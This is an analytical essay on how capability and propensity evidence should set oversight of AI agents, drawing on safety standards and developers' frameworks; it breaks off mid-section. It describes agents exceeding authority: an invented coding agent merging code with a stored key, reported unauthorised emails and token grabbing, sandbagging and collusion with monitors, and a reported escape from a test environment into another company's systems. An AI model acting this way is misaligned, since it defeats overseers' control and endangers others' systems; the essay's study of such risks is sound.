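# Capability evidence and propensity evidence in deciding how much oversight an AI agent needs

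## The question, the two kinds of evidence and a running example

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Organisations use agents to edit code, fill in web forms and change customers' bookings, and much of the appeal is that nobody has to approve every step. But somebody still has to decide how closely to supervise them. Close supervision takes up the time the agent was supposed to save, while loose supervision lets mistakes through. Governments face a larger version of this trade-off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists rules on the access and permissions of AI systems among the decisions for policymakers. It notes that restricting these systems may mean losing benefits, while deploying them broadly may raise risk if safeguards prove inadequate.

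Deciding how much to supervise an agent gets hard when the agent could exceed its authority but seldom does so in tests. One reviewer will want to base supervision on what the agent can do, because that limits the damage it could cause. This reviewer relies on capability evidence, which shows whether an agent can do something when somebody pushes it or helps it to try. Another reviewer will want to go by what the agent tends to do, because that is what the organisation will see from day to day. The evidence for this is propensity evidence, which shows how often an agent does something unprompted, under stated conditions. How much supervision can each kind of evidence justify, alone or together with the other?

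Real agents produce this mixture. In February 2026 NDTV quoted a report by the AI developer Anthropic on its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the report, the model had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and during internal pilot use Anthropic had seen "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", the digital passes that give a program access to an account. Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model as "very low but not negligible".

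### An invented maintenance agent

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company runs an agent that maintains a large body of software. The agent reads bug reports, edits its own working copy of the code, runs tests and proposes changes. A human engineer then decides whether to merge each change, which means adding it to the shared version that everyone else builds on. The company's rules let the agent propose changes but forbid it to merge them or to use stored credentials. These credentials are the passwords and access keys that other programs need to log in, and they are often left in configuration files.

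The company first runs two tests. In one, testers push the agent to break these rules, and it breaks them in 14 of 20 attempts. In the other, they give it 1,000 ordinary maintenance tasks with no such pressure, and it breaks the rules twice. The agent will handle 500 tasks a day once it is in service, and a manager has to decide how closely to supervise it before it starts.

The agent's granted authority is the set of actions that the people responsible for it have permitted it to take. In this example, the agent may propose changes but not merge them. Its effective authority is the set of actions it could complete with its abilities, tools and credentials, permitted or not. The 14 successes show that the agent's effective authority is larger than its granted authority. An overstep is any action the agent takes outside its granted authority.

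This definition leaves out harm and motive. The agent oversteps if it merges a good repair because the responsible engineer is on holiday, but not if it proposes a bad change and the engineer merges it. A count of oversteps is a count of actions, so it doesn't depend on any view about whether the agent "wants" something.

### Ability, opportunity and tendency

Suppose a configuration file holds a key that would let the agent merge its own work. An overstep can change the shared code only if the agent's task gives it access to that file, the agent can work out what the key is for and use it correctly, and it goes ahead when it could have stopped and asked.

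If each task offers at most one such opening, the relation is a product:

P(completed overstep) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given an opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt)

An opportunity is a task or moment when the agent had a chance to overstep. Opportunity depends on the work and the access that comes with it. Tendency is the middle term, and the last term is mostly ability.

The product explains why the two oversteps in 1,000 tasks are harder to interpret than they look. Many maintenance tasks give the agent no opportunity to overstep. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, with no key in sight, does not show restraint by leaving the keys alone. Some of the other 998 tasks may have included an attempt that failed without anybody noticing. Only the tasks in which the agent could have overstepped, and did not, are evidence of restraint. The denominator of a propensity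 rate should therefore be the number of opportunities, which nobody has yet counted in the example.

The terms of the product also affect one another. A more able agent will spot openings that a weaker one misses, so a change of model can raise the number of oversteps even if the tendency to take an opening stays the same. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes the related complaint that existing propensity tests often mix tendency with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. As a result, an agent that lacks the skill to overstep can look well-behaved.

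Research on how people might lose control of AI systems distinguishes the system from its surroundings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stix and colleagues (2025) call capabilities and propensities the "intrinsic" factors, and chose to analyse the extrinsic ones, which are permission, deployment context and affordances (roughly, what the surroundings make possible). The distinction matters in practice because the manager in the example can probably do little about the model's skills or habits before the starting date, but could have the key removed from the file this afternoon.

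### Why access counts as part of capability

What an agent can do depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the software layer that connects a model's output to the outside world, including its tools, permissions, memory and checks. The model proposes an action, and the harness determines whether and how the action changes anything. The paper therefore calls agent capability "mediated capability". It points out that a model may do well on a benchmark while the harness around the deployed version grants credentials too broadly, a problem that a test of the model alone would miss.

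*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* draws finer distinctions between kinds of capability. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues wrote it at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has available, such as internet access. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances at all. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do after obtaining more affordances for itself. In the paper's example, a language model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Adding them is a reachable capability because the model could find an online calculator.

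The three senses of capability differ sharply for the maintenance agent. Any good coding model can write the command that merges a change, so merging is one of the agent's absolute capabilities. It is a contextual capability only if the agent's working environment already allows that command. If the environment does not, but the agent can search the company's files, find a key and log in with it, merging is a reachable capability. Effective authority is closest to reachable capability, and a tester who looks only at the official list of the agent's tools will tend to underestimate it.

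The 14 successes in 20 therefore apply only to this model, with these tools, in an environment where these keys were accessible. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) say that evaluators should always identify the exact system under test and its operational context, including the settings, the auxiliary tools and the compute or query budget. The figure would overstate what the agent can do if the company locked its keys away, and understate it if the company connected the agent to a new deployment tool. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances, even if the system itself has not changed.

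Outsiders can often see what an agent has access to, but much less often where anyone could stop it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents on agents. They found that the handling of tools was clearly visible in 40 of them, while the placement of checkpoints, the moments at which a person or a policy can halt an action, was clearly visible in 6. They caution that these counts reflect only what is public, since companies may have undisclosed controls.

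### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between the two kinds of evidence entered AI evaluation in 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). The paper proposed two families of evaluations. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and cover skills such as attacking computer systems, deceiving people and making long plans. Alignment evaluations test whether the model has the propensity to apply its capabilities harmfully. The paper also advised evaluators to study models both with and without external tools, for much the reason given above.

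Shevlane and colleagues used capability evidence to set a presumption of danger that propensity evidence would have to overcome. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities were sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. To deploy such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model will behave as intended. They expected that assurance to be difficult to obtain. For example, an agent's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a genuine chance to prevent the shutdown.

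It is unclear how far this presumption applies to a maintenance agent. Shevlane and colleagues were considering harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, where even one failure is too many. An engineer can usually reverse a bad merge, so it is more reasonable to give some weight to how often such failures are expected. Misuse of a credential may be different, because the company cannot always undo what an agent did in somebody else's system.

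Later work has put more weight on propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the study of propensities as finding out how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. According to CSET, Georgetown University's policy research centre, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. Researchers now treat propensity as measurable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer what they call the first formal framework for measuring it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides scoring rules for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity, but not for a tendency to exceed one's authority.

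Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. They write the disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. To measure it, one holds the system fixed, varies the situation and records how the probability changes. The features that matter for a capability are those that make the task harder, while those that matter for a propensity are incentives, which in this account include whether the request makes the behaviour seem justified and whether there are signs of monitoring.

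On this view, neither of the company's results yet measures the agent. The company would have to replace the 14 in 20 with a curve showing how success falls as it guards its merges better. The two in 1,000 reflects whatever mix of incentives those tasks happened to contain, and that mix would be different in a week of urgent outages, with frustrated engineers asking for a fix by any means. This view seems right as an ideal, but it is demanding as a standard for practice. Voudouris and colleagues concede that no mature theory yet identifies which features of a situation drive behaviours such as deception, so the manager will have to decide without a full curve.

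### Four grades of oversight

An oversight grade is the level of human or automated supervision that an organisation assigns to an agent. The example uses four grades, invented for illustration. A consequential action here is one that changes anything outside the agent's working copy of the code.

| Grade | Supervision | What happens if the agent tries to merge its own change |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | People review the logs afterwards | The merge takes effect, and a reviewer may find it later |
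| G2 | A person or program monitors a sample of the work | The merge takes effect, and the monitor can catch it only if the sample includes that task |
| G3 | A person or program watches live and can stop the agent | The monitor can halt the merge if it recognises the problem in time |
| G4 | A person approves each consequential action in advance | The merge waits for a decision |

For G4 to be effective, the company has to build the approval step into the system so that the agent cannot bypass it. If the step is only an instruction to the agent, an agent that finds a working key can merge without asking anyone.

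A manager who looks only at the 14 successes in 20 will lean towards G4. At 500 tasks a day, G4 could produce a steady stream of approval requests, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval can lead to habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. If the manager looks only at the two oversteps in 1,000, they will lean towards G1 or G2, which assumes that the test tasks resembled the real ones and gave the agent a reasonable number of chances to overstep.

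## Grading by designed authority, and where learned agents break it

Safety engineers faced a version of this choice long before language-model agents existed. Software in aircraft and weapons can cause accidents, so they had to decide how much checking each part needs before people rely on it. Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each software function by how much harm an accident could do and how much control the function has. The grade does not depend on how often the function fails.

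The scheme is still in use. The department issued an amended edition in September 2023, and a working group has since listed 62 gaps as candidates for a future revision (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to the service's safety rules, keeps the five control categories but labels them A to E. The definitions and values below come from the 2012 text.

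### Severity, control and rigor

MIL-STD-882E normally treats risk as a combination of how severe an accident would be and how probable it is. Severity has four categories, and an accident belongs to a category if it could have any one of the results listed:

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
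| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The department prefers to estimate the probability of an accident from representative data on how often the hazard occurs. A manufacturer, for example, can test a thousand valves and count the ones that stick. But the department holds that most software is written for one application, so the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be drawn from historical data. Engineers therefore replace probability with how much control the software has over the hardware.

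They express that degree as a software control category, from 1 for the most control to 5 for none. The table below gives the categories in shortened form. Its last four columns show the software criticality index, which engineers determine from the category and the severity of the accident.

| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
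| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous hardware, and nobody and nothing can step in safely to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
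| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and provides no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index in turn determines the level of rigor, or how much analysis and testing the function must undergo, and what happens if that work is missing.

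| Index | Minimum work | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have judged that the function has no bearing on safety | None |

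A programme manager who lacks the money for index 1 work must either find it or prepare a formal case for somebody with the necessary authority to accept a high risk. The matrix sets the minimum work that engineers need to do before they can assess risk, and the Department of Defense cautions that it is not itself a risk assessment.

This comes close to grading by capability. A function that can fire a weapon without anyone being able to intervene gets index 1 even if it has never misfired in a test, because the matrix doesn't consider how well the function has behaved. The first reviewer in the previous section used much the same reasoning in wanting to supervise the maintenance agent according to the damage it could do.

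However, the department leaves out probability because, it argues, nobody can estimate it well. For hardware, it asks for frequency data wherever good data exist, so it does not treat frequency as irrelevant. Its argument is therefore weaker for agents to the extent that testers can measure how often agents overstep. Testers can easily run an agent on 1,000 tasks and count the oversteps, but it is much harder to show that those tasks represent the work the agent will meet in service. Without that evidence, the count has the same defect that the department saw in historical data on software.

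### The maintenance agent in the matrix

MIL-STD-882E applies to the invented maintenance agent only by analogy, because the department wrote the categories for software that controls hardware, and the agent changes other software. If the shared code included the company's billing system, and a bad merge could cost $2 million before anyone reversed it, the hazard would be critical.

As designed, the agent belongs in category 3 because it proposes a change and an engineer completes the command by merging it. The category also requires several independent safeguards for each hazard, so one engineer's approval would not be enough. The company might add automatic tests that the agent cannot edit and a second reviewer for billing code. Category 3 and a critical hazard give index 3, which requires the company to analyse the requirements and architecture and test safety in depth.

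But the key in the configuration file would let the agent merge the change itself. If merged code goes live at once, nobody has a chance to stop the harm, so the agent's effective category is 1. The index is also 1, and the company must analyse the design and the code as well. If the company instead holds merged code for an hour while an independent program checks it and can reverse it, category 2 fits better. That gives index 2, which adds the design analysis but not the code analysis.

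The analogy is harder to apply to the code analysis. Reviewers of a conventional program can read the instructions that determine when it issues a command. They can do the same for the software around a language model, but whether the model uses a key depends on numerical weights acquired in training, which nobody can review line by line like code. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) describes a related difficulty in its guidance on AI in military aircraft. It finds that AI and traditional software differ significantly in low-level requirements and how to verify them, and considers that it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve these differences "without architectural mitigation", meaning help from the design of the surrounding system.

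If the company cannot complete the index 1 work, it would have to record the risk as high under the rule for missing work. Someone senior would then have to accept that risk, or the company could change the architecture so that the agent cannot complete a merge. Removing the key is probably the cheapest option, and it would put the agent back in category 3.

How much the mistaken category matters depends on the severity of the possible harm. Moving from category 3 to category 1 raises the index by two steps if the hazard is critical, and by one step if it is catastrophic or marginal. If a bad merge could never cost more than a few thousand dollars, the hazard is negligible and the index is 4 in either category. In that case, the manager would not have skipped any required work by misjudging what the agent can reach.

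MIL-STD-882E also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then change the design to make an accident less severe or less likely, then add engineered safety features, and then add warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on these alone for critical or catastrophic hazards. The company's rule against using stored credentials is a procedure, so if the key stays in the file, the company is relying on the weakest kind of protection against a critical hazard.

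The department adds that no amount of training or warning can justify listing a hazard as eliminated. It means training people, but the point also applies to a model. Further training might teach the agent to leave keys alone more reliably, perhaps much more so, but the hazard would still exist as long as the key worked.

The manager wants to grade the agent and then choose the supervision, but in MIL-STD-882E the chance to intervene helps determine the grade. Prior approval that the agent cannot bypass (G4) would support category 3. Live monitoring with the power to stop the agent (G3) would support category 2, provided that the monitor is independent and quick enough. Reviewing the logs afterwards (G1) prevents nothing, so it leaves the agent in category 1. Sampled monitoring (G2) does the same for every task outside the sample. A company can therefore reduce the analysis it must do by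 supervising more closely, but only if the supervision can stop the action.

### Control on the diagram and control in practice

Engineers assign a control category by studying the design to see which commands the software issues, where those commands go and who has to complete them. This works fairly well for conventional software, because a function with no connection to the final switch does not search for another way to close it. Faults may cause such software to send the wrong command at the wrong time, but the command still travels along a route that analysts can trace.

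An agent with general-purpose tools can carry out a sequence of actions that nobody designed, as the maintenance agent does when it merges with a stored key. The design diagram shows a category 3 function, which may accurately record what the engineers intended, but the diagram is a poor guide to what the agent can complete.

When engineers place an older software function inside a larger group of connected systems, the Department of Defense expects them to re-evaluate its control category and examine each interface for ways the function might now contribute to an accident. Doing the same for agents would help, since every newly connected tool is a new interface. But the re-evaluation starts from the interfaces somebody has listed, and a forgotten key in a configuration file is unlikely to be on the list.

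The US Army is already adapting its version of these methods to AI. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) reports that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun to update its software safety regulation for applications that contain AI. The office favours a technique called system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts draw the control structure of a system, including people and machines, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. A controller may cause a hazard by failing to take an action, by taking one when it should not, by acting too early, too late or out of order, or by continuing an action too long or stopping it too soon.

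This technique is attractive for agents partly because it covers hazards in which nothing has failed. When the maintenance agent merges its own change, every component may be working correctly, including the agent. An analyst who asked "what if the agent provides the merge command?" would find the problem without assuming a fault, but would still have to think of connecting the agent to that command. Mutuel describes the approach as an avenue, not a complete solution, and warns that existing hazard analyses may be poorly suited to the flexibility and uncertainty of some AI systems.

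### Scales that name the human's role

Other researchers have proposed scales specifically for AI agents. On these scales, a higher number means more independence, the reverse of the numbering in MIL-STD-882E.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as the developers' decision about how far an agent should work without its user. They separate it from capability, because developers can require a very able agent to ask before each action. They also separate it from the range of tools an agent has, since an agent with only a calculator might run all day without supervision while one with many tools might keep stopping for feedback.

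Their five levels name the role of the user:

- At L1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- At L2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over its work.
- At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads the work and asks for advice and preferences.
- At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs credentials or wants permission for a consequential action.
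- At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

The maintenance agent fits L4 best, since it works alone until an engineer has to merge the change. Like Shi and DiFranzo, Feng and colleagues worry about careless approval. They add that a misaligned agent might exploit its user's inattention to gain more autonomy, and that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

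They propose autonomy certificates to show that an agent stays at its level. The developer would give an outside body the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and then certify a maximum level for that agent in that environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

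Read strictly, this proposal would deny the maintenance agent an L4 certificate, because the agent broke its rules twice in 1,000 tasks and Feng and colleagues set no tolerable rate for such behaviour. The developer would have to change the agent or its surroundings and apply again. In practice, an outside body that tested the agent on only a few dozen ordinary tasks would probably see no violation and issue the certificate.

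The paper also sketches a test for choosing the level, which fits less well with the idea of autonomy as a design decision. Testers first run the agent without user help. If it reaches a chosen success threshold on the main tasks, they classify it as L5. If it falls short, they allow user approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches the threshold. The level depends on the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed.

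This procedure mostly measures how much help the agent needs. An agent that waits for approval would stall when nobody answered, and the testers would rightly place it below L5. But an agent that found a key and finished the job without permission would pass without help, and so would an agent whose tasks never required approval. The test would give both the same level, although only the first exceeded its authority.

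### Permission as a separate scale

A group at ExxonMobil separates permission from capability more fully. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each system two ratings. Its Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, describes what it is technically able to do. Its Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, describes what the organisation permits. The permitted levels have informal names based on the human's part in the work:

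| Level | Informal name | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out the work, calling the agent for single tasks |
| A2 | Instructions on | Ask for advice and take every action themselves |
| A3 | Eyes on | Supervise an agent that carries out a workflow |
| A4 | Mind on | Set goals and constraints without approving individual steps |
| A5 | Mind off | Set policies and delegate the decisions |

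Reviewers begin with capability, which limits permission, so a C3 system cannot receive more than A3. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the lowest level they can assign, the organisation should redesign the system before deploying it.

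The company has applied the scheme to two systems in service. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its component agents are each rated C3, but together they can break a goal into steps and pursue it, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4. They allowed it only A3, because a repair job without oversight could corrupt other data downstream. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil field operations. It is rated C3 but is allowed only A2, which means it may only advise, because wrongly sized equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well.

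The maintenance agent's 14 successes in 20 would matter mainly as evidence of capability. The paper places advanced coding agents at C4, and the company could still hold the agent at A3. Zheng and colleagues regard a gap between the two ratings as a deliberate and acceptable choice. Their rules might even permit the agent to merge its own work at A3, which allows actions that people can reverse, such as committing code to a shared repository. The merge would then no longer be an overstep. Using a stored credential on somebody else's system would be harder to justify as reversible.

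This process has no separate step for considering the two oversteps in 1,000. Reviewers could consider them when they ask whether the risk is acceptable, but the framework does not specify how much a low rate should count. It relies on controls to keep an agent at its permitted level. For the drilling-data system, these include passing the user's identity through to every tool, limiting how many times the agents can repeat a loop, and keeping audit records that nobody can alter. Some of these can block an action, but an audit record only helps people find out about it later. On this approach, even a single overstep is a reason to inspect the controls, because it shows that the agent's effective authority does not match its permission.

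### Grading what the agent did in evaluation

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, start from recorded behaviour. They survey AI systems that help to run online services, for example by diagnosing outages and restarting failed components. Each system receives a level according to the strongest thing it did, during evaluation, without a new human decision:

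| Level | Role | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Offline analytic | Scores or ranks data that people supply |
| L1 | Copilot | Explains and recommends |
| L2 | Read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing |
| L3 | Supervised operator | Carries out actions that a person has approved |
| L4 | Bounded closed loop | Carries out reversible actions within limits that people set beforehand |

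Zhao and colleagues assign a system's level without regard to what its architecture might permit in principle. One system writes automation scripts intended for supervised use, which would be L3, but they classed it as L1 because its evaluation tested only whether the scripts worked. Of the 22 systems based on language models that they audited, 14 were at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4.

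Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence separately, from an untested concept to a controlled comparison in live service. Neither L4 system had been through such a comparison. One had a user study involving 20 engineers and five incidents, and the other had tests in interactive simulations. The systems with the most authority therefore had the weakest evidence, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the danger of the experiment, since measuring the errors of a system that acts requires exposing a live service to them.

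The survey leaves out general coding agents, so its levels also apply to the maintenance agent only by extension. Because the level follows the strongest behaviour rather than the typical one, two unapproved merges in 1,000 tasks would count as much as 200. An agent that could merge but never did in testing would keep its lower level. The level therefore depends on how evaluators test the agent. They might never see a merge if they used only ordinary tasks, but would see one almost at once if they tried to provoke it.

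Zhao and colleagues leave open whether an unauthorised action should raise an agent's level or count as a violation at its existing level. They want evaluators to report unauthorised actions as a measure of safety, and to penalise an unsupported attempt to change something more heavily than a redundant query. They also insist that claims about an agent be limited to the setting in which it was tested. A thousand clean tasks in an isolated copy of the company's systems would be a reason to let the maintenance agent watch live work without being able to change it, but not yet a reason to let it merge.

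## How AI developers' safety frameworks use each kind of evidence

The companies that train the most capable AI models assess them under their own rules, usually called safety frameworks. A framework sets out what the company will do before it trains, uses or releases a model that could cause severe harm. It specifies what evidence obliges the company to add safeguards. It also needs to explain what evidence would satisfy that obligation and let the company go ahead.

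Under developers' written safety frameworks, capability evidence mostly determines when a model needs further safeguards. Developers use propensity evidence later, as one of several ways to argue that a capable model is safe enough to use. During 2026, however, OpenAI also held models back because of how they behaved, which its capability thresholds alone would not have required.

These frameworks deal with disasters, so a bad merge by the hypothetical maintenance agent would be far too minor for them to cover. The agent's manager still faces a problem like the developers', because the agent can break its rules but seldom does.

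### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI uses it to track three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

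In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy from only a general goal.

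Under its safety framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it must also have them during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

The tests behind these ratings are meant to measure only capability. Evaluators use the model's strongest settings and the best available supporting software. They also use a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, creating one if necessary, because refusal is a propensity and OpenAI wants to exclude it from the measurement. A model that could write an attack program but always declines still counts as able to write one. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on capability, because somebody may later find a better way to elicit it.

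OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership can then approve or reject the group's recommendations.

The framework gives propensity a smaller place, in a list of "Research Categories" that OpenAI studies but does not track in the same way. Two of these categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, combine ability with propensity. Sandbagging means responding to an evaluation very differently from how the model would perform under real conditions. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving people and colluding with other models that are supposed to monitor it. If OpenAI finds this in a model that already has High or Critical capabilities, its case for the safeguards must hold up despite that finding.

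Under that rule, a harmful tendency therefore makes the test harder for a model that has already crossed a capability threshold, but by itself triggers nothing in a weaker model. This is reasonable for harms on the scale OpenAI's framework covers, since a model that cannot mount a serious cyberattack will not cause a catastrophe by trying. It would be a poor rule for the maintenance agent, which needs only ordinary coding ability to do the damage.

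### What OpenAI accepts as protection against its own model

Once a model is over a threshold, OpenAI considers two ways in which it could cause severe harm. A malicious user could exploit it, or the model could cause the harm by itself because it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against what its developers intend. For the second danger, OpenAI lists five claims that could support a case for deployment. They rest on quite different evidence:

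| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | Main kind of evidence | Counterpart for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself | Capability | Already refuted by the 14 successes in 20 |
| Value alignment | The model consistently avoids harmful actions in new settings, without instructions | Propensity | It leaves keys alone even where no rule mentions them |
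| Instruction alignment | The model consistently follows instructions that rule out the harm | Propensity | It obeys the ban on stored credentials |
| Reliable and robust oversight | People and AI monitors detect harmful actions and prevent them | Performance of the supervision | A monitor stops the merge in time |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to do the harm | Access and permissions | The company removes the key |

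Good behaviour can therefore help to meet the duty, and so can an architecture that restricts what the agent can do. OpenAI calls these "potential claims" and does not say how many a case needs, or what rate of bad behaviour would defeat one. The word "consistently" sets a high standard for the two claims about behaviour. The maintenance agent's two violations would make that standard hard to meet, so the manager would do better to rely on architecture, which MIL-STD-882E also ranks first.

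Under OpenAI's framework, a model's good behavior does not change the finding that it is capable. A committee judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the framework contains no formula for weighing capability evidence against propensity evidence. The committee can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose narrower conditions of use.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, a reason unrelated to how OpenAI's own model behaves. It must first conclude that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

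### Does High cyber capability trigger the duty alone?

OpenAI and its critics disagree about when these protections against a misaligned model are required. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) traces the dispute to February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to receive a High rating in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards its policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy requires them only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause harm on this scale.

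The text gives some support to both sides. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, and attaches no further condition. Long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the danger. There OpenAI explains that a model with that ability, if it could also get round monitoring or sandboxes (closed computing environments that keep a program from reaching anything outside), might leave the company unable to track all its other risks. OpenAI reads this description as limiting when the safeguards are required.

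Another rule in the framework slightly favours the critics. In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a misalignment report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked area. This rule would not be redundant even if High cyber capability were enough on its own, because it would still extend the duty to models rated High in biology or self-improvement. The wording therefore favours the critics, but OpenAI has a fair argument based on the purpose of the safeguards.

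The two sides disagree about which capabilities trigger the duty, and neither argues that good behaviour would lift it. OpenAI's reading has a practical weakness because it makes the duty depend on two capabilities, one of which is long-range autonomy. That is a Research Category, a class in which OpenAI puts some capabilities because it cannot yet measure them rigorously. The duty can therefore fail to apply because nobody has established that a model has long-range autonomy.

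In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy". Johnson also thought that the models would meet the Critical threshold on a plain reading, although he conceded that the threshold was vague. It refers to attacks "of all severity levels", and this incident may not have included the most severe kind.

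Johnson uses something the models did as evidence of what they can do. That inference is sound, because a model that successfully oversteps its limits has shown that it can. Inferring that a model can't break out because it never has is much weaker, since it may have had no reason or no chance to.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. If a company supervises only models it rates above a certain capability level, underestimating a model can leave it unsupervised.

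### Two Astra models, two reasons for caution

OpenAI followed its framework fairly closely in its next large decision. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It also noted that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

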